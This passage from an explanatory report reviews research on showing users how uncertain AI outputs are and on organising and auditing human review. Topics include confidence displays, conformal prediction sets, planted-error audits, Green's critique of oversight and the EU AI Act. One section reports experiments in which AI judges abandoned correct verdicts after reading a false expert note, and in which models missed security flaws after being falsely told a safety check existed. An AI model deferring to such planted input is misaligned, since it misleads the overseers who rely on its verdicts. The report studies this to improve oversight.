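The standard of correctness needs just as much care. Ren had GPT-5 recheck samples of 50 answers that Lynx had passed, using only three guideline passages. For the largest model, with its most detailed instructions, the recheck implied that 96% of all answers were unfaithful, compared with fewer than 1% in the main analysis. Ren attributes this to long answers containing sound clinical advice that wasn't in those passages. If an audit of withheld outputs used such a standard, it would count many rare valid outputs as errors, and the threshold would appear to be working well.

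If the expert checks 30 withheld outputs on rare subjects and finds none valid, up to about 10% of all withheld outputs of this kind could still be valid.

When the expert finds some valid outputs, their share can be checked against the threshold formula. In the example, 30 of the 70 withheld rare outputs are valid, or 43%. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 9, release requires 75%, so lowering the threshold to release them all would do more harm than good. Sending them to a reviewer would be worthwhile only if the reviewer caught at least 79% of the wrong ones.

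## Telling users how uncertain an output is

An output can be wrong whether it passes the threshold or is flagged for review. Whoever sets up the software has to decide what users see beside the output. They can show nothing, or show one or more scores as numbers, colours or words, perhaps with a note on what the scores leave out. Researchers have compared many of these options, mostly by testing them on members of the public.

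### Whether to show a score

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had 272 people judge whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and job. Four of the five groups had help from an AI that was right in 80% of cases. Everyone did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each case whether they were right.

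| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The accuracy on similar people came from a second program, which had grouped people according to how often the AI was right about them.

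The two groups that saw a separate figure for each case did significantly better than the group without AI, and slightly better than the AI's own 80%. But the researchers ran the group without AI separately, so people who saw only the prediction are a fairer comparison. The gains over that group were 3.5 points for the confidence score and 2.5 for accuracy on similar people. The paper's figures imply a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the larger gain is borderline and the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

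The figures also did some harm. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and the researchers had chosen these eight so that four displayed a low figure and four a high one. People who saw either kind of figure were less likely than people who saw only the prediction to follow the wrong predictions with low figures, but more likely to follow those with high figures.

This experiment also suited a score unusually well, because participants could learn from 50 immediate corrections how far to trust a confidence of 70%. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and a lawyer may never find out. If a local test shows that a score barely separates right outputs from wrong ones, it is better not to show it, since people may act on it anyway. An organisation can also keep a good score hidden from users and use it only to choose which outputs go to a reviewer.

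### The whole answer or its parts

A single score for a long summary doesn't show the reader which statement to doubt. Software can also score individual reasoning steps or words, and Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether the extra detail helps. They gave eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions to 192 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in medicine. GPT-4o-mini had answered each question in advance, and half of its answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open the links in the AI's answer or search the web.

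The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first group saw the answer with no score, and the second saw it with a bar showing one percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw uncertain words shaded red and could adjust how uncertain a word had to be to be shaded.

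| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display reliably improved accuracy. The group with one score did worst, but the difference could be due to chance.

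Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people accepted more answers without getting better at telling right from wrong. Because half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, the same shift would have raised accuracy by nearly five points, but so would anything else that made people more willing to agree.

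Participants who saw scores on reasoning steps, by contrast, clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%, and were more likely to say that they had based their answer on the AI. Other click figures in the paper don't match these, so the drop in clicks is more certain than its size. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself and saw less need for an outside one.

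The drop in checking didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, perhaps because these participants were poor at checking. One said they had carefully verified the information and felt very confident, but got only half the questions right. A pharmacist who stopped looking things up would probably lose more accuracy.

The evidence on checking is stronger than the evidence on agreement. The researchers compared each display with the no-score group on ten measures, making 30 comparisons in total. They found six significant differences, where chance alone would be expected to produce one or two. Three concern reliance and checking in the group with scored reasoning steps, and all three are in the same direction. The rise in agreement is the only significant difference for shaded words, so that result needs replicating.

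The experiment also can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the scoring method, which varied between displays. The model stated its confidence in the whole answer and in each reasoning step, but the researchers then adjusted the step scores. The shading came from word probabilities. The diagram also laid out arguments in a way the other displays didn't, so it may have worked partly as an explanation.

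Word probabilities are a doubtful basis for the shading. In the earlier warfarin example, the model gave the wrong dose a very high probability, so the shading would leave it almost white, and a reader could take it as confirmed. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

### Numbers, colours and words

People prefer colours to bare numbers, at least when the colours are accurate. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a large technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films that was about half wrong. The employees saw the answer first without marks and then in six versions, which showed scores for either single words or phrases in one of three styles. One style coloured every part from red (false) to green (true),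 another coloured only the doubtful parts, and the third gave a number for each part.

All six versions increased trust in the AI. The average rating was 2.63 out of 7 without marks and between 3.21 and 3.62 with them, even though the marks showed that much of the answer was false. The increase may be reasonable, because a system is more useful when its errors are marked. But the researchers had written both the answer and the scores by hand, and the scores were accurate. Real scores can be wrong, so the same trust in them would be misplaced.

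Three of the four coloured versions also made the answer seem easier to check, while the numbers made no significant difference. About 53% of participants preferred scores for phrases, and 27% for words. The study didn't measure whether anyone found more errors. Everyone saw the unmarked answer first, so the later versions may have seemed easier to check partly because people already knew the text.

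A system can also express doubt in a phrase. *U-Lens* (2026) notes that such phrases may come naturally to users because people express doubt the same way in conversation. But the phrases are imprecise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer when different words came before it.

| Words before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
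| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the two phrases may differ by only four judgments. But the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be due to chance.

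*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 404 people, provides the best evidence that phrases expressing uncertainty can improve decisions. When the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with the AI less often and gave more accurate answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but…", had weaker effects in the same direction that were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person wording works better.

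A phrase about uncertainty that makes people less likely to agree with an AI's answers will raise accuracy only if enough of the affected answers are wrong, so it has to appear mainly where the risk of error is high.

Language models can't be relied on to choose the right places to express uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models favoured decisive answers and used few hedges. In a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, models stated an average confidence of 94%, and their confidence stayed near the maximum whether their explanations were good or bad. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user's words showed anxiety. A frightened patient could therefore get less information about risk than a calm one.

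The software could choose the phrase based on a score that the organisation has tested. For instance, "I'm not sure, but" could appear only on outputs in a score band where a quarter have turned out to be wrong. Microsoft's design guidance recommends expressing doubt in the first person and gives "I am 60% confident that…" as one example. If a model's stated confidence is nearly always 94%, it would need correction before such a number was useful.

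### A set of possible answers

Software can show every answer that remains plausible instead of attaching a score to one. For a chest X-ray, it might show "pneumonia or heart failure", with a longer list when the model is less certain. Conformal prediction, the method described earlier for deleting doubtful claims, can also build lists that are guaranteed to contain the right answer at least a set percentage of the time, such as 90%. Statisticians call this rate coverage, a different meaning from the share of outputs released.

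The developer needs *n* labelled cases. For each one, the developer notes the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and then sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the value in position

*k* = ⌊(*n* + 1)α⌋,

where α is the share of lists that may leave out the right answer and the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 cases and an α of 10%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest probability. The list for a new case contains every answer with a probability at or above the cut-off. By the same reasoning as for deleted claims, the right answer falls below the cut-off at most 10% of the time if the new case resembles the labelled ones.

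Suppose the cut-off is 0.10, and the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.62, heart failure 0.25 and a blood clot 0.08. The list then contains pneumonia and heart failure. If the patient has a blood clot, the list omits the correct diagnosis, which is one of the permitted failures.

The 90% is an average over all cases. Out of 1,000 cases, 800 might get a single answer that is right 98% of the time, while 200 get a longer list that contains the right answer only 58% of the time. The overall rate is 90%, but a doctor who saw "90%" beside one of the longer lists would trust it far too much.

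In a 2024 trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues found that people were more accurate with lists of possible answers that varied in length with the model's uncertainty than with fixed-length lists that had the same guaranteed chance of containing the right answer. This supports varying the length, but it doesn't show that a list is better than a single answer.

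Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared conformal lists with the model's single best answer and with fixed-length lists. On easy images, people who saw conformal lists did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. Conformal lists had some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the lists were short. One likely reason is that extra options are mostly distractions on an easy image, but on an unfamiliar image the model's second choice may well be right.

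A longer list signals doubt without telling the user which answer to act on. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still don't have a good understanding of how people use these lists, or how they should. The guarantee covers whether the right answer is on the list, but a doctor also cares about how much harm a wrong choice could do. The paper warns against using a single experiment to pick the best guarantee level for everyone. A hospital could reasonably try short lists of diagnoses, because the next step is often a test that distinguishes between them. Lists would be much less useful for drug doses, because the nurse has to give one dose.

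### Sources and explanations

A user who doubts an AI's answer needs evidence to resolve the doubt. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use such evidence in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check with an AI. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. Some also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of why the AI was uncertain.

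Participants rated the documents the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right or how certain it was. Those who saw an explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. Participants tended to rely on the AI's explanations if they trusted it more and on the documents if they trusted it less.

In a small pilot for the experiment, people who had unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore set a limit of five minutes per claim and asked people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The design of the score may not matter much when someone has the evidence and time to read it.

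But the evidence has to be easy to reach. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on sources only 22% to 28% of the time. References can also mislead people who don't open them. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant, and this trust typically falls once they check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust when the support is weak. In Do and colleagues' study, numbered references raised trust from 2.63 to 3.40 but made the answer seem harder to check.

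Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence in an experiment with 162 people. Participants judged 15 pieces of information that an AI had apparently extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of these were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI explanation.

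The paper gives average accuracy *a* and the share of answers that people accepted, *c*. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of wrong answers that people spotted is

½ + (*a* − *c*)/(2*e*).

The last two columns below are estimates from these averages.

| Evidence beside the answer | Time per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
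| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people with explanations missed more than half of the errors. They made up for it by accepting nearly all the right answers. If these rates stayed the same in a workplace where only 5% of answers were wrong, accuracy would be 95% with explanations, 90% with the full article and 84% with three paragraphs. A manager who looked only at accuracy would choose explanations, even though people using them missed the most errors.

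Explanations did the most harm when answers combined several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal. For simple facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three kinds of evidence. People also trusted the original AI more when they saw an explanation, although they rated the explanation no more trustworthy than the article or the paragraphs.

But Irons and colleagues had told the model that wrote these explanations to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while telling participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. An explanation that gave the case for and against might do less harm. The researchers also excluded articles for which people hadn't opened enough of the evidence, so the results show how well people checked answers after opening the evidence, but not how often they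 would open it.

For a tool that summarises patient records or cites cases, the best-supported choice is to put the relevant passage next to each statement, with the full document one click away. The passage lets users catch a contradiction quickly, and they may need the full document to find something the summary left out.

### Stating the limits of a score

Common advice includes giving users frequencies such as "1 in 15", telling them what the software didn't check, avoiding the word "verified" and stating the error rate among unflagged outputs. This advice is sensible, but the experiments above provide only indirect evidence for it.

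The closest evidence on stating an error rate comes from Behzad and colleagues. Telling people that the AI was right 80% of the time raised the odds of following its advice by about 31%, without clearly improving their accuracy. The estimated increases were almost the same for right and wrong advice, although the increase for wrong advice wasn't statistically significant. A true statement about a system's limits can therefore encourage people to follow its advice if the limits sound reassuring. The figure for similar people varied from case to case, but it was still a percentage. The experiment didn't test explaining in words where the AI tends to fail, which an earlier review found more promising than general warnings.

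| Advice | Closest test among these experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Express doubt in the first person | Tested directly | Less agreement with the AI and higher accuracy |
| State overall accuracy | Tested directly | More agreement, no clear gain in accuracy |
| State accuracy on similar cases | Tested directly | A gain of 2.5 points, possibly due to chance |
| Say what wasn't checked | Headlines marked "TRUE", "FALSE" or left unmarked | The marks removed the extra trust in unmarked headlines |
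| Avoid "verified" | References beside a partly false answer | Trust rose, but no one compared the word with an alternative |
| Give frequencies | No comparison with percentages | Only proposed |
| State the error rate among unflagged outputs | No direct comparison | Only proposed |

The advice in the last four rows is still worth following. "Case found in database" is more accurate than "verified" for a tool that only looks up cases. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, the notice might read, "In our last test, about 1 in 15 unflagged summaries contained an error. The software doesn't look for missing drugs."

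Some readers may still take this to mean that 14 out of 15 summaries are fine and stop checking. Microsoft's guidance warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises testing them with the system's users. Such a test should count the wrong outputs that people accept, the right ones they reject and how often they open the source. Smaller effects require more wrong outputs to detect. A hospital would need about 30 independent judgments of wrong outputs for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 74% to 40% in the share of errors spotted. It would need about 550 to distinguish 74% from 81%.

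## Organising and checking human review

Even when a screen displays uncertainty well, the organisation must decide which outputs people review, whether they form a view before seeing the AI's answer and score, what other evidence they can consult, how much time they have and who is accountable for the result. Many policies require only a "human in the loop" and don't specify these choices, but the experiments suggest that adding a person isn't enough.

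### Whether adding a person helps

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples.

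People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result is at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns.

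| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works worst where staff are weaker than the AI at the task, which is also where an organisation has most reason to buy it. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

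Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results. This finding averages over good and bad scores, so it doesn't prove that a well-tested score is useless. The standard of comparison is also demanding, because it is whichever of the staff or the software did better in the experiment. An organisation can't always know in advance which that will be, and luck tends to inflate the better performer's result.

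The pattern seems to hold for generative AI. In a follow-up covering 420 papers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

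People working with AI did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause, but it is a reasonable first approach to try.

### Which outputs to send to people

The most common way to divide the work is to release high-scoring outputs and send low-scoring ones to a person. This raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the AI on the low-scoring outputs. A low score suggests that the AI may be wrong, but the person may be wrong too, since questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people.

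In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested rules for choosing between human and AI answers by confidence, using more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini. The questions covered factual knowledge, science, long texts and the detection of deception. On 952 test questions, the AI answered 68.9% correctly and a majority vote among people got 49.9%. The best rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

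Even a perfect rule would have gained little, reaching only about 78%, because the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to those questions. On the deception tasks, its AUROC was about 50%, no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues then looked more closely at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Some participants answered these without help, while others saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

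| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without help | 28.4% |
| AI alone | 37.7% |
| People who saw the AI's top two answers | 38.3% |

Handing these questions to people without help would have lowered accuracy by nine points. Seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting answers the AI already had right, which adds nothing to the result. People tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

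The researchers attribute this to over-reliance. But people who saw the AI's answers did no worse on the questions it got wrong than people working alone, so the answers didn't clearly mislead them on average. The questions may have been too difficult. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, and its participants weren't specialists. A pharmacist checking a doubtful dose against the patient's record has training and evidence that these participants lacked.

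Disagreement between two automated judges may be a better reason to call in a person. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer questions about European heart-disease guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and checked them against the guideline text. GPT-5.4 then rechecked 300 of the claims GPT-4.1-mini had accepted and disputed 11.

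A hospital doctor reviewed all 11 disputed claims and 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27%), compared with two of the 89 others (2.2%), a ratio of about twelve to one. With only five errors, the true ratio could be very different, but such an uneven split would be unlikely if both groups had the same error rate.

This supports sending disputes to people first. Checking the 11 disputed claims found three errors, while checking 11 claims at random would have found about a third of an error on average. But if 2.2% of the 289 undisputed claims were wrong, there were six or seven more errors, and a reviewer who checked only disputes would have found about a third of the total. The paper suggests that a second judge could catch most of the remaining errors. That conclusion relies on the doctor's sample, which included every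 disputed claim but less than a third of the others.

The second judge was the model that had written the answers, so it may have approved some of its own mistakes. A model from another developer might flag more of them.

People also need to check the claims that the software flags. Masimov and colleagues checked 606 flags by hand and found that only 284 marked real hallucinations. The software had rewritten the flagged claims automatically, and these rewrites introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers. Some of the claims had been correct before a false alarm triggered the rewrite. In medical or legal work, it would be safer for a person to confirm each flag before the software changes the text.

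Repeating the automated check also helped. One run caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, depending on how the software searched the guidelines, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The extra computing cost little, but a real office would have to deal with more false alarms.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent opinion. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that interrupt quick acceptance, such as making people commit to an answer before the software shows its own.

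Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several such steps with simply displaying an explanation beside the AI's recommendation. The steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the versions that helped them most. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition".

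The steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that thinking longer can't settle whether a patient will be violent, whereas rereading a document can settle what it says. The same paper cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone.

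Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for the National Health Service last reviewed in 2023, describes a procedure in which the clinician records an opinion, sees the AI's prediction and then records whether the opinion has changed. Any conflict between the opinion and the prediction is obvious at once, and the hospital keeps a record that it can use to investigate mistakes. The recording has to be quick, or it will distract clinicians from the patient.

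That guidance is based on interviews and a reading of the literature, not a trial. According to the same guidance, showing the AI's prediction late can make clinicians more likely to wrongly reject it. This is consistent with the logic-puzzle experiment, in which participants answered first and often rejected correct advice afterwards.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that judging first cuts the share of wrong outputs people accept from 50% to 30%, but raises the share of correct outputs they reject from 5% to 10%. Assume also that rejecting a wrong output leads to the right answer and rejecting a correct one leads to a wrong answer. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, judging first changes accuracy by

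0.20*e* − 0.05(1 − *e*).

Accuracy improves only when more than 20% of outputs are wrong. When 10% are wrong, accuracy falls from 90.5% to 88%, even though people accept far fewer errors; at 30%, it rises from 81.5% to 84%. An organisation may still prefer the lower accuracy if accepting an error is much more harmful than rejecting a correct output.

On these invented but plausible figures, having reviewers judge an output before they see the AI's answer suits flagged outputs better than routine ones, because a larger share of flagged outputs are wrong. Limiting the step to flagged outputs also saves time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much interruption can increase mental effort, lower performance and reduce trust. Staff who find the step tedious may also enter a token opinion just to reach the AI's answer.

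### Second reviewers

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work separately. In NHS breast screening, two people read each mammogram in isolation and a set procedure resolves their disagreements. Health Education England considers this a good model for work with AI. If two reviewers each catch 75% of errors independently, together they miss about 6%, but they miss 25% if the second sees the first's verdict and goes along with it.

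Reviewers who work separately can still make the same mistake. Two lawyers who read the same AI summary can both miss the same omission, so the second reviewer needs different evidence, such as the original judgment.

AI reviewers are also swayed by earlier verdicts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether other AI systems had completed their tasks. The judges could run code and inspect files, but one false note attributed to an expert overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In most of the two Claude models' reversals, the model had worked out the right answer before deferring to the note.

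Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that falsely telling models that code contained a safety check lowered their detection of real security flaws by up to 19 points. Falsely telling them that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, partly because they looked for the check and found it. An organisation that uses AI as a second reviewer should therefore not show it the first reviewer's verdict, especially if that verdict is reassuring.

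### Time and responsibility

The number of outputs in the queue limits how carefully people can check them. A reviewer who has six hours a day and needs five minutes per output can properly check 72. If the software sends 200, the reviewer has less than two minutes for each and will have to skim or skip most of them. The organisation then needs more reviewers or fewer referrals. If it keeps the same referral threshold and hopes that staff work faster, it will in effect be releasing unchecked outputs under a reviewer's name.

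Reviewers also need a reason to look for errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A manager who measures only how many cases a reviewer closes discourages the reviewer from looking for errors.

Accountability can also lead to defensive decisions. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a doubtful spot for legal reasons. Reviewers need the authority to reject an output and some assurance that a well-reasoned rejection won't count against them, because review has little value if accepting the AI's answer is the only safe choice for the reviewer.

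### Sampling released outputs

Once a system is in use, someone has to keep checking a random sample of the outputs it releases, as well as the ones it withholds.

If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

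| Outputs checked, no errors found | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Finding one error in a sample of 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. The limit also rises if the expert misses errors. If the expert catches only 75% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 1.3%. Because errors tend to cluster, sampling 300 separate documents is better than sampling 300 sentences from ten documents.

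Small regular samples can miss a sharp rise in errors. If an update raised the error rate to 3%, a monthly sample of 50 would have a 22% chance of containing no errors.

When some outputs are riskier than others, the expert can check more of the risky ones and then weight the results. This is how Masimov and colleagues estimated the error rate among accepted claims. Disputed claims made up 11 of the 300 and the rest 289, so the estimate is

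(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) ≈ 3.2%.

The raw share of five errors in 100 would have been too high because the doctor had checked every disputed claim. The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7% and reflects one doctor's judgment.

Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand recommend re-evaluating every AI tool at least once a year (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*). They also advise testing again after a new version or a change of scanner. They cite a breast-screening product whose update changed the share of women it recalled so much that the threshold needed resetting, and a survey in which most users did not regularly assess their AI's accuracy.

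For continuous monitoring, Brady and colleagues suggest comparing the AI's results with radiologists' final reports. This takes little extra work, but the radiologist has usually seen the AI's result before writing the report. If radiologists start accepting the AI's errors, agreement rises and the software appears to improve. The comparison can reveal a sudden change, such as a problem with one scanner, but measuring accuracy requires a sample of cases read by someone who hasn't seen the AI's output. For software that works without a radiologist, they suggest occasionally checking random samples against the truth.

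### Planted errors and override rates

Sampling shows how many errors get through, but not whether a low number is due to the software or the reviewers. An organisation can test the reviewers directly by planting outputs it knows are wrong in the normal queue and counting how many they catch. Airport security has long used this method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 75%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. If the same reviewers caught 30 real errors at that 75% rate, there were probably about 40 in total, so they missed about ten. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Real errors found in earlier audits make better test material than invented ones, which may be too obvious.

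Organisers can also use planted errors to measure automation bias, by randomly giving half of them a high reliability score and the other half a low one. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors with low scores but only 50% of those with high scores, the score is changing how carefully they check. The test should also include correct outputs with low scores, to show how often reviewers reject valid work.

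The software must remove each planted error before it can reach a patient's record or a court filing, even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not where. Knowing this may make them more careful during the test than they would otherwise be, so the measured catch rate is probably too high.

Organisations often rely on a simpler figure, the share of AI outputs that reviewers override. By itself it proves little. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override. The override rate is

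*er* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Very different reviewers can have the same override rate. In the table below, ten of 100 outputs are wrong, and each reviewer overrides ten outputs. Overriding a wrong output corrects it, and overriding a correct one introduces an error.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 10 | 0 | 0 |
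| Chooses at random | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Always mistaken | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Without review, there would be ten errors. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, as it was among the radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs.

Time records can identify some approvals that were too quick to involve any checking, such as a ten-page summary approved in four seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the summary, because they may have left the page open for ten minutes while answering the phone.

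### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring human oversight can therefore make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

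Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the decision.

The evidence in this section supports the first half of his argument. Reviewers often fail to correct an AI that is better than they are on average, and *Osorio v. Kilmer* shows the limits of a written rule, since the police department's own policy described a face match as only a lead. But the evidence also includes cases where people improved on the AI, as they did with the bird images. Oversight can work when reviewers are good at the task and have something to check.

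One reply to Green's objection is to make the rules stricter. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that European law already demands effective oversight, so appointing a reviewer and issuing a warning isn't enough. They want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and they want both the developers and the users of a system to be accountable for the result. This would meet part of the objection if regulators can tell whether oversight is effective.

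Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to keep decisions with humans. A person refused bail may reasonably want a judge who can hear an objection and give reasons, even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes. This is a good argument for having a judge, but it doesn't justify a faulty algorithm, and it fails if the judge merely repeats the software's answer.

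Removing the reviewer also removes a safeguard against unexpected failures. Brady and colleagues point out that radiologists usually catch an AI's errors before they finalise a report, and that software working alone would need much stronger monitoring. Green and his critics can therefore agree on measuring what reviewers catch as a practical test. An agency has a much better case for its system if its reviewers do well at catching deliberately planted errors than if it can only show a written description of their role.

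### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the system must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override an output.

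Article 26(2) separately requires deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

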